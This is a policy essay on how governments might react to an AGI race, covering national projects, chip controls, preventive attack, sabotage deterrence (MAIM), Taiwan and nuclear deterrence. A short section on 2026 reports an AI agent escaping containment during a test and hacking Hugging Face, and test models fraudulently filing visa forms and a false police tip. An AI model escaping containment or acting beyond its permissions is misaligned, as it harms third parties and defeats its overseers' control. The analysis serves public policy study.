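Participants also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Many wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether an AGI lead would last.

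The same evidence therefore produced very different advice, depending on what people already believed. This suggests that a trigger event would not automatically lead to emergency action. A president surrounded by believers in first-mover advantage might act on a weak report, while another might ask for more evidence until it was too late to act. RAND designed the exercises to last two hours and need no preparation. The second turn was also written in advance, so nobody found out how Beijing would have responded to an aggressive American move.

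### National projects and control of private laboratories

A government that believes the evidence has many options short of sabotaging or attacking its rival. The most ambitious is a national project to build AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed that the United States run several such projects in parallel. The think tank's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* noted that China already had two institutes openly pursuing AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, while the United States had no named national programme.

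Whether a national project would speed up AI development depends on what is slowing it down. American laboratories have no trouble finding investors, so public money might add little. A government could help more with electricity, building permits, data that no company can buy, and protection against spies.

The nearest American equivalent so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI and government data. According to E&E News's *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*, 24 technology companies attended the first official meeting and signed memorandums of understanding with the administration. The companies kept their own laboratories and continued to compete, so it has little in common with the Manhattan Project beyond the scale of its ambition.

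A government could also take over the laboratories. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which the United States and its closest allies, fearing a catastrophe, nationalise computing resources, data centres and talent. In this scenario, other governments may start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. Nationalisation meant to prevent a catastrophe could therefore make one more likely by starting a race.

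American presidents have limited power to seize companies. In April 1952 Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a more practical tool, because it lets a president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. A president might use it to requisition computing power from private data centres without taking ownership of them.

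Merging laboratories pools their computing power, but reorganisation takes time. If work stops for *d* months and then runs *s* times as fast, the project makes up the lost ground *s* × *d*/(*s* − 1) months after the stoppage begins. If the government merged three equal laboratories, and research speed rose with the square root of computing power, the merged project would work about 1.7 times as fast as each laboratory did alone. With a six-month stoppage, it would catch up about fourteen months after work stopped. In Two Moonshots, China hoped to finish in twelve months, so the gains from such a merger would have come too late. The square root is only an assumption, and a well-run merger might lose weeks instead of months. However, a merger would also end the competition between laboratories that try different ideas.

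The US government has chosen milder forms of control. In the June 2026 memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure that no one, including companies, could disable or alter without prior approval an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That secures the military's supply, though it could make some companies reluctant to sell. The administration also reviews leading models before release, which slows sales but not research, because the laboratory can keep using the model to build the next one.

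### Secrecy and chip controls

Secrecy can protect a lead by making it harder for rivals to copy, but it can also reveal that a project exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Joseph Stalin that the West must be working on a bomb. If the best American AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, Chinese analysts would probably draw a similar conclusion.

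Strict secrecy would also slow a laboratory down. Many of the Chinese-trained researchers in American laboratories could fail or refuse a security check. Everyone else would have to share less with colleagues and wait longer for approvals. The measures in the June memorandum include new high-security computing facilities for future AI systems. These may take years to build, so they would help in a long competition but not in an emergency.

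Chip controls mainly slow the rival, but they do little at first because chips already in its data centres keep working. Cutting off rented computing power works faster, because the owner of an overseas data centre can close an account in a day. Chip controls speed up the country that imposes them only by leaving more chips for its own companies, and they cost its chipmakers sales. They also give the rival a strong reason to make its own chips, so in the long run they could shorten the lead they protect now.

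### Sputnik and DeepSeek

People usually cite Sputnik as the precedent for a trigger event. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, and Americans realised that a rocket able to do that could also carry a nuclear warhead to their cities. President Dwight Eisenhower said publicly that the satellite itself didn't worry him, and he meant it. He had photographs of the Soviet Union taken by U-2 spy planes, but he couldn't mention them.

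Congress and the press were much more alarmed. A committee of experts urged Eisenhower to build many more missiles and a national system of fallout shelters, but he rejected most of its advice. The government set up a new military research agency in February 1958. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July and one funding science education in September. The biggest reforms took nine to eleven months. None of them was aggressive, and most made the country stronger whether or not the Soviets were ahead.

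The alarm was also largely mistaken. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that they had only a handful of long-range missiles. Some of the American reaction did raise the danger of war. In December 1957 the United States offered its allies medium-range nuclear missiles to reassure them, and the ones it put in Turkey became part of the Cuban missile crisis five years later.

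Pavel and colleagues (2023) imagined a Chinese Sputnik moment in AI, in which Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy announce a breakthrough that surprises the world and makes American leaders fear for their military position. The experts consulted for the study thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese developer, released a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones, at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. In April the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. American chip controls were therefore looser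 at the end of the year than before the release, even though it was the shock that most resembled Sputnik. Officials evidently did not believe that China was about to gain a decisive advantage, or they cared more about trade.

### Washington's response to the models of 2026

In 2026 governments had to respond to AI models that could find and exploit security flaws in critical systems, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The United States began with testing. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the Commerce Department reached agreements in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It also renegotiated its existing, similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

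Trump postponed a broader executive order in May and signed it on 2 June. The order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies can voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for this review and the final order allows 30. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and the memorandum that followed it as a turn towards caution after a year and a half of leaving companies fairly free to act as they chose.

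In July an OpenAI agent escaped containment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House first responded by monitoring the incident (Revell 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, among others, to settle the details of the voluntary review (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

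This came within two weeks of the Hugging Face incident, but the timing probably had more to do with the June order, which had given agencies 60 days to write a classified procedure for testing models' cyber skills. That deadline fell at the start of August.

The White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes someone calling that decision "baffling", and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers complained about an "ad-hoc" strategy. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That seems plausible, because a company that refused would risk a quarrel with a government that had already called Anthropic a supply chain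 risk. Without a published text, outsiders can't tell how strict the rules are, and foreign governments may assume the worst.

On 4 October, the anniversary of Sputnik's launch, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Five days later, Anthropic told the force that its own models had fraudulently used government and other systems. One test model had sent the State Department 20 visa applications through a public web form, but the department processed none of them. Another submission gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

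The Force responded the same day. Its leaders declared that every AI company must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement left the penalties and means of enforcement unclear. This was the fastest American reaction of the year and the first that officials openly called mandatory, although the incident was one of the least harmful. The timing may have had more to do with a new office wanting to establish its authority, and with several earlier incidents, than with the visa forms.

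### How China and Britain responded

China reacted to the American models mostly with warnings. Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that by August officials were privately anxious about Mythos, a powerful model that China could not access. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, publicly named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen listed six dangers from AI, starting with threats to the country's political security.

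AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how Beijing had also been preparing for that risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the government introduced a safety framework in 2024 and expanded it in 2025. The government is now writing rules for AI agents that would leave decisions about an agent's actions with its user. This work began well before Mythos, so most of it is ordinary regulation rather than an emergency response.

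Chinese observers can see a threat even in fairly mild American measures. In June, Wang Daning argued in a Chinese military newspaper that the voluntary review was part of an American bid for AI hegemony. Wang also argued that the National Security Agency's involvement would help create a new kind of military-industrial complex, in which the government controls who may use the best models. American critics complained that companies had watered down the same order. An openly declared national project would surely alarm Beijing much more than a voluntary review.

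Britain relies mainly on the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests leading models, often before release. The institute depends on American companies choosing to share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from the British testers until the United States had secured its own systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House thus treated a close ally as a risk. An emergency could leave allies knowing less about American AI when they most needed to assess it.

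As far as public reporting shows, none of the three governments took over a laboratory or threatened another country because of these models and break-ins. The American measures came within weeks or months and were mostly voluntary, and Washington and Beijing also opened formal talks on AI. This is some evidence that governments will not panic at the first alarming sign. But the signs so far have been mild. No government believed that Mythos gave the United States power over China, and the break-ins did limited damage. American policy still tightened, from requesting early access to models in June to demanding incident reports in October. The American government also has more people in place to act quickly on the next alarm, real or false, than it had a year ago.

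## Why a state falling behind might attack first

A government that is falling behind in AI and expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight now, even if it has the facts right and its rival agrees on them. This would be a preventive attack, whereas in a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it thinks its enemy is about to. The argument that one state could take over the world assumes that its rivals will fail to stop it, so it depends partly on when they would try force and whether force would work.

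### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side has a motive to hide its real strength and resolve. Another is the commitment problem. A rising state can sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its neighbour may therefore prefer to fight now, while the two are still evenly matched.

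Before the First World War, some German generals favoured going to war with Russia soon because they feared it would be too strong to fight by about 1917, when it expected to finish a programme of rearmament and railway building. Historians still disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell traced the problem to large, rapid shifts in power. An example with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Two states dispute something worth 1 unit in each of ten equal periods, or 10 units in all. In the first period, the declining state would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and the winner would keep everything from then on. After that period, its rival has much better AI, and the declining state's chance of winning falls permanently to 5 percent. In a war at any time, each side would lose the equivalent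 of 20 percent of all the value still to come.

If the declining state attacks at once, it can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of the total value. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the entire value of the first period, which is 0.1 of the total. From the second period on, a war would be worth 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 to the declining state, so it could no longer credibly threaten to fight, and its rival would not need to give it anything. The declining state therefore attacks, because peace yields at most 0.1.

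Both states do worse than they could have, even though neither has made a mistake. War gives each 0.3 of the value and destroys the remaining 0.4. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 0.4 in every period and its rival 0.6. The deal fails because both know from the start that the rival would break it in the second period.

If the declining state's chance of winning instead falls by 5 points a period, reaching 5 percent only in the tenth, war is worth 3 units to it in the first period and 9 × (0.45 − 0.2), or 2.25 units, in the second. To keep the peace, the rival only has to make up the difference of 0.75 units, which it can do because the first period is worth 1 unit. It then gives up 0.65 units in the second period, 0.55 in the third and so on, until the threat of war becomes worthless in the seventh. These concessions prevent a war, even though the declining state ends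 up just as weak as before.

In this model, war breaks out when the value of fighting drops by more than one period's worth from one period to the next. Even a sudden, permanent fall from 50 to 42 percent would be enough. The losses from war also matter. If a nuclear war would inflict losses on the declining state equal to 60 percent of all future value, attacking would be worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is worse than surrendering everything. In the first example, an attack is worthwhile only if the losses are below 40 percent.

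Several of the model's assumptions favour war. It assumes that an attack settles the dispute for good, that the rival can't transfer value from later periods in advance, and that the rival takes everything once it is strong. The last assumption is especially doubtful. If the declining state expected to keep a quarter of the value in each later period, because its rival wanted trade or disliked ruling foreigners, peace would yield up to 0.325 and it would not attack. The model also assumes that both sides value distant periods as much as the present one, but many leaders care more about surviving the next few years.

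### Four things leaders would weigh

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. It develops a framework of four variables and uses it to examine three scenarios for preventive war. RAND later published a version of the study.

The first variable is the size and speed of the expected shift in power. A leader who expects AI to spread slowly through factories and armies will think there is time to catch up. Mazarr writes in a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that most reports suggest Chinese experts expect this kind of gradual competition. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Judged by this variable alone, the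 risk of a Chinese attack looks low for now, but a trigger event could change these beliefs quickly.

The second is whether an attack would work. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, but Iraq then began a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack on an AI project could fail in the same way if the victim rebuilt the project somewhere safer. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker could not stop AGI development by hitting a few critical sites, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

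The third factor is how much the attacker risks with each method. A cyberattack might carry little risk, while a missile strike on another nuclear power could lead to the attacker's own destruction. A government that finds a low-risk method may therefore use it even if it would never choose war. What happens next depends largely on whether the victim treats the attack as an act of war.

The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They might expect a war, or excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a fight, partly because few people in London thought the Americans would use their strength to attack Britain. Beijing and Washington trust each other much less. A Chinese leader who expected American AI to end Communist Party rule would see little to lose by attacking first.

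Burdette and Demelash found that an attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and even more likely if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Clark sees a problem for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make officials more willing to attack. But keeping officials uninformed doesn't seem safer, because they would be unprepared for the first real shock.

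*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the study, rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms and concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might have better weapons, whereas a state that was behind would have to act on a forecast and attack an opponent that was already strong.

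The leader may therefore be more dangerous than the state falling behind. The commitment problem applies to it too, because a state with a monopoly would lose a lot of power if a rival caught up. Some Americans already think this way. In the CNAS report on AGI, Stokes suggests that if China came close to AGI first, Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres.

All four variables concern what leaders believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and governments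 cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but the two governments have so far moved towards secrecy.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty can make leaders more aggressive or more cautious. In the ten-period example, a declining state that isn't sure its chance of winning will fall should attack if it thinks the probability of the sudden fall is above about 26 percent. That threshold is low enough that a single unreliable report about a secret project could push a government's estimate past it. But if war would destroy 60 percent of future value, the state shouldn't attack even if it is certain of the fall, so fear of nuclear war deters an attack more than doubt about AI does.

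### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage could let a state avoid both war and surrender. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals meet any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, states would instead threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

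Oscar Delaney of IAPS reduces the theory to three claims, taking the United States as the leader: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, China will sabotage American AI to prevent this, and the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. China's fear need not depend on American intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that even allies would worry about an American project that might lose control of its AI.

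Rivals could escalate in steps. They could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run, then move to deniable physical sabotage. Missile strikes on data centres would be a much greater escalation, and Delaney ranks nuclear weapons as the most extreme option. Starting with milder actions gives the victim a chance to negotiate. It also shows that the attacker is serious, which matters because China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

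Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They also want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and letting each other verify what their data centres are doing. The first claim has some support. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they give off so much heat, and Hendrycks and Khoja say most AI laboratories have remarkably lax security. The supply chain for advanced chips also has a few fragile links. AI projects are therefore vulnerable to sabotage, but MAIM also requires rivals to be willing to attack and the leading states to fear that they will.

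There was little sign of either in 2026. When American companies built models that alarmed Beijing, Chinese officials warned about cyber threats but did not publicly threaten the laboratories, and the companies kept building. A defender of MAIM could reply that nobody had yet crossed the line by making a bid for dominance. That is a fair answer, but it means the theory is still mainly a prediction.

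Delaney gives the three claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the previous ones hold. Multiplying them gives a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays American AI by at least six months. These numbers are one researcher's judgement. The second and third claims also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back instead of conceding.

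At least one state has already attacked data centres. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran then published a list of other technology companies' sites. According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, it called them legitimate targets because they served its enemies' power. However, Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI. It also struck sites in the Gulf, whereas a Chinese strike on Virginia or Texas would be an attack on the American homeland.

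### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Critics doubt that a government could say in advance which AI developments it would attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem, because no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human researchers. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, objects that this process might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months or years.

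Even if they are right about the timing, the threshold is unclear, because a company can always keep a few people nominally in charge. An attacker would have to decide whether a laboratory where humans made 5 percent of the decisions had crossed the threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can also deter. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested where the threshold lies. Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite conclusion from the same policy, that China might not dare to sabotage a data centre. If vague threats protect the American power grid, they should also protect American AI projects to some extent. They would protect least against small, deniable attacks, which are also the least likely to stop a project.

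Hidden projects are another difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might train models across many scattered sites or build data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects are too large and hot to move underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. Their argument is stronger for now, but that could change if researchers found ways to train powerful models with much less hardware.

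Critics of MAIM also disagree about how much an attacker would have to destroy. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that computing power is still very centralised. Both may be right, because delaying the leading project might require hitting only a few sites, while crippling a whole national industry would require hitting many more.

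Sabotage that only delays the leader might let a rival overtake it if the race is close. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine. The rival would then be three months ahead, and the leader would have a reason to sabotage it in return. If the delay were only three months, the rival would still be behind and would have to attack again, against better defences. Stealing the leader's model might suit the rival better, since a copy narrows the gap without destroying anything.

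Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether even effective sabotage would deter anyone. They point out that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Abecassis similarly argues that an attack would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 5, and sabotage would stop it nine times out of ten. Going ahead is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, while giving up is worth nothing, so the government goes ahead.

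Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because it forces the developer to spend money on protection and discourages the riskiest methods. They also see it as a route to cooperation, which is the stronger reply. If both countries could agree to slow down together, and the government valued that agreement at 20, it would prefer this to a gamble worth 5. The threat works much better when combined with an offer of such an agreement, but the agreement needs a way to check that nobody is cheating.

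The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories and ready to act on ambiguous signs. Training runs often fail because of ordinary bugs, and a government that expected sabotage might blame its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments will fear each other's projects whether or not anyone calls the situation MAIM. But a public doctrine of sabotage would encourage armed forces to prepare for it, and those preparations would look threatening.

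This danger is hard to avoid, as conflicting advice about hardening data centres shows. Burdette and Demelash recommend hardening because an attack that is likely to fail is less tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against some kinds of hardening because rivals could see them as a drastic escalation. The effect depends largely on timing. Once the leader has moved its project into a mountain, a rival has little to gain from attacking. During construction, however, the rival may conclude that it has a year left in which an attack would work, and this kind of sudden decline makes fighting attractive in the ten-period example. Hardening would be safer if it came before anyone thought AGI was close.

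Some critics would give up threats of sabotage altogether. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and, above all, resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also call for a more resilient AI industry and new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this is risky, but it would preserve the chance of an outright American victory. For that reason, it would also give China the most cause to attack early.

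Russia may be a more likely saboteur than China. It has many nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry, so it cannot hope to win the race and would lose little if rivals retaliated against its laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might even prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. MAIM is usually described as a contest between two leaders who both have AI projects to lose, and it would be much less stable if it included a third country with no such project.

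### When the United States considered striking China's nuclear programme

In the early 1960s, American leaders faced a similar decision about China's first atomic bomb. Chinese and American troops had fought in Korea only a decade earlier, and Mao Zedong had spoken as though China could survive a nuclear war. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

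American officials studied options much like those on MAIM's ladder. The military considered diplomatic pressure, sabotage, a blockade and air strikes. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and discussed sending commandos against the nuclear sites.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power much less than others feared, because China would remain far weaker than the United States and would probably stay cautious. An attack might only delay the programme, and the Americans could not be sure that they had found all the important sites. He judged that the benefit didn't justify the political damage or the military risk.

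On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. They preferred to let China test a bomb, but were willing to reconsider if war broke out for some other reason. They also decided to approach the Soviet government again, but it still gave no help. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

The test exposed two American errors. An intelligence estimate in August had concluded that China probably would not test a bomb before the end of the year. Analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese had used enriched uranium, so American planes might have bombed the wrong plants. Analysts made these errors even with photographs from satellites and spy planes, and it is harder to judge what software a data centre is running than what a nuclear plant is making.

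Burdette and Demelash's variables explain the decision well. The power shift would be slow because China would need many years to build missiles that could reach the United States. An attack might not work and could lead to a large war, and the president's advisers did not think a later conflict was inevitable. But Kennedy had been more willing than Johnson to consider force, although the facts were much the same. If Kennedy had lived, or if Khrushchev had agreed to help, the United States might have attacked.

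The case is encouraging but only a partial guide to a race for superintelligence. The United States was the stronger country and would remain so whatever China did, so it could wait, like the state in the gradual version of the ten-period example. A government that expected to be helpless within a year would have a much stronger reason to accept the risks of attacking. Deterrence against an attack on China is also far stronger today, because in 1964 China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

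### How a crisis could spread through Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all in factories owned by one company, TSMC. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has traditionally left unclear whether its forces would defend the island. A confrontation over AI could therefore become one over Taiwan, even if neither government wanted it to.

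If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American laboratory was two years from superintelligence, they might stop ships and aircraft from leaving Taiwan. This would cut off most of the new chips going to American data centres without an attack on American soil. American export controls already deny China many of the best chips, so China would lose fewer advanced chips than the United States would. But it would still lose a great deal of trade and the ordinary chips its factories buy from Taiwan.

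Like chip controls, a blockade of Taiwan would be slow to take effect. It would come too late if superintelligence were three months away. If superintelligence were five years away, a blockade could do real damage, but China would have less reason to panic. A blockade might also preserve the American lead, because if both sides stopped getting new chips from Taiwan, the United States would keep its large advantage in computing power until China could make enough chips of its own.

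Washington would then have to choose between accepting the blockade and sending warships to escort merchant ships. A collision or a nervous captain could start the shooting. If the fighting grew, China would have a strong military reason to strike American bases in Japan and Guam, and striking those in Japan would probably bring Japan into the war. Both sides would attack satellites and computer networks. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could leave a government unaware that an enemy had already compromised its forces. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

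Data centres in the United States would become more likely targets at this stage. Delaney thinks attacks on them would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan. In peacetime, the main reason not to bomb a laboratory is fear of starting a war. Once a war has begun, much of that reason is gone, and the laboratory may be designing weapons for the enemy. American commanders would have the same reason to attack Chinese data centres.

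Taiwan's chip factories might not survive an invasion. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that China would have less to gain. Even if the factories survived, China would have trouble running them because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts and software. It could cut off the United States' access to the factories much more easily than it could use them itself.

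The worst danger is that attacks meant to win a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one. Some radars, satellites and communications serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If China lost several of them and also feared that American AI could find its missiles, its leaders might think they had only hours to use those missiles. American leaders could make the same mistake about Chinese attacks on their satellites. The crisis would be much harder to stop after the first attack on a base or a data centre, because neither side could take back a missile strike, whereas China could lift a blockade in a day.

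## Whether a lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A state could win the race to superintelligence, survive every attempt at sabotage and still not rule the world, because Russia or China could answer its demands by threatening to destroy its cities. The takeover argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, that a lead in AI gives a state power over nuclear-armed rivals. If that premise is false, the winner gets a richer economy and a better army but still has to bargain with those rivals. LawAI, a think tank, finds it easy to imagine that the first country with AGI could immediately defeat any other in a war, but treats second-strike capability as the key consideration.

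In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon borrows an idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy. An army once had to beat the enemy's army before it could hurt the enemy's people at will, but a state with nuclear missiles can skip that step. A state's size and wealth therefore matter much less than they did. Before 1945, a state as small and poor as North Korea would have needed a powerful ally to survive, but now its own nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade.

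Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that merely wants more power. On this view, a state with much better AI might win a fight over an island or a border province, but it could not safely march on a nuclear-armed rival's capital.

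### What would be left of an arsenal

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile. The same team's *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* puts China's stockpile at about 620, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. If China led in AI instead, it would face about 3,700 American warheads, according to the team's *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. Suppose an attack destroyed 95 percent of each arsenal:

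| | Stockpile | 5 percent of it | On missiles or at bomber bases | 5 percent of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 220 | 1,796 | 90 |
| China | 620 | 31 | perhaps 34 | 2 |
| United States | 3,700 | 185 | 1,770 | 89 |

Thirty-one warheads would be enough to hit each of the thirty largest American cities. But China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think that up to 34 may have been on missiles in January 2026, and they are unsure even of that. A surprise attack in peacetime that also destroyed the storage sites might leave China with two usable warheads instead of thirty-one. In a crisis, China would probably begin mounting the rest on missiles, so the same attack would become much less effective within days.

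Each of Russia's newer missile submarines carries about 64 warheads, according to the table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*. An attacker who missed one of these submarines at sea could therefore lose more cities than one who missed twenty missile trucks.

An attacker who wants to lose no cities must destroy every launcher. If each attack on a launcher succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all *n* launchers is *r* to the power *n*. With 100 launchers, a 90 percent chance of complete success requires an *r* of about 0.999. At 99 percent reliability, which would be very high for any weapon, the chance of complete success is only 37 percent, and at 95 percent reliability it is about 0.6 percent.

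Russia has 198 launchers for mobile long-range missiles and 13 missile submarines. Leaving aside its silos and bombers, an attacker would need to destroy each of these 211 targets with 99.95 percent reliability to have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99 percent reliability, about two would survive on average.

The assumption of independence matters because real failures would often have a common cause. If a single computer virus could disable every launcher, the attacker would need it to work only once. But if Russia had fooled the attacker's tracking system, dozens of launchers might survive. Relying on a common system therefore makes both complete success and complete disaster more likely. If there is a 10 percent chance that the tracking system is wrong, even perfect weapons can't raise the chance of complete success above 90 percent.

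World domination would also require disarming more than one country. An American government with a 90 percent chance of disarming China and an independent 90 percent chance of disarming Russia would have an 81 percent chance of disarming both. A Chinese government would also have to consider Britain and France, whose alliance with the United States commits them to defend it.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

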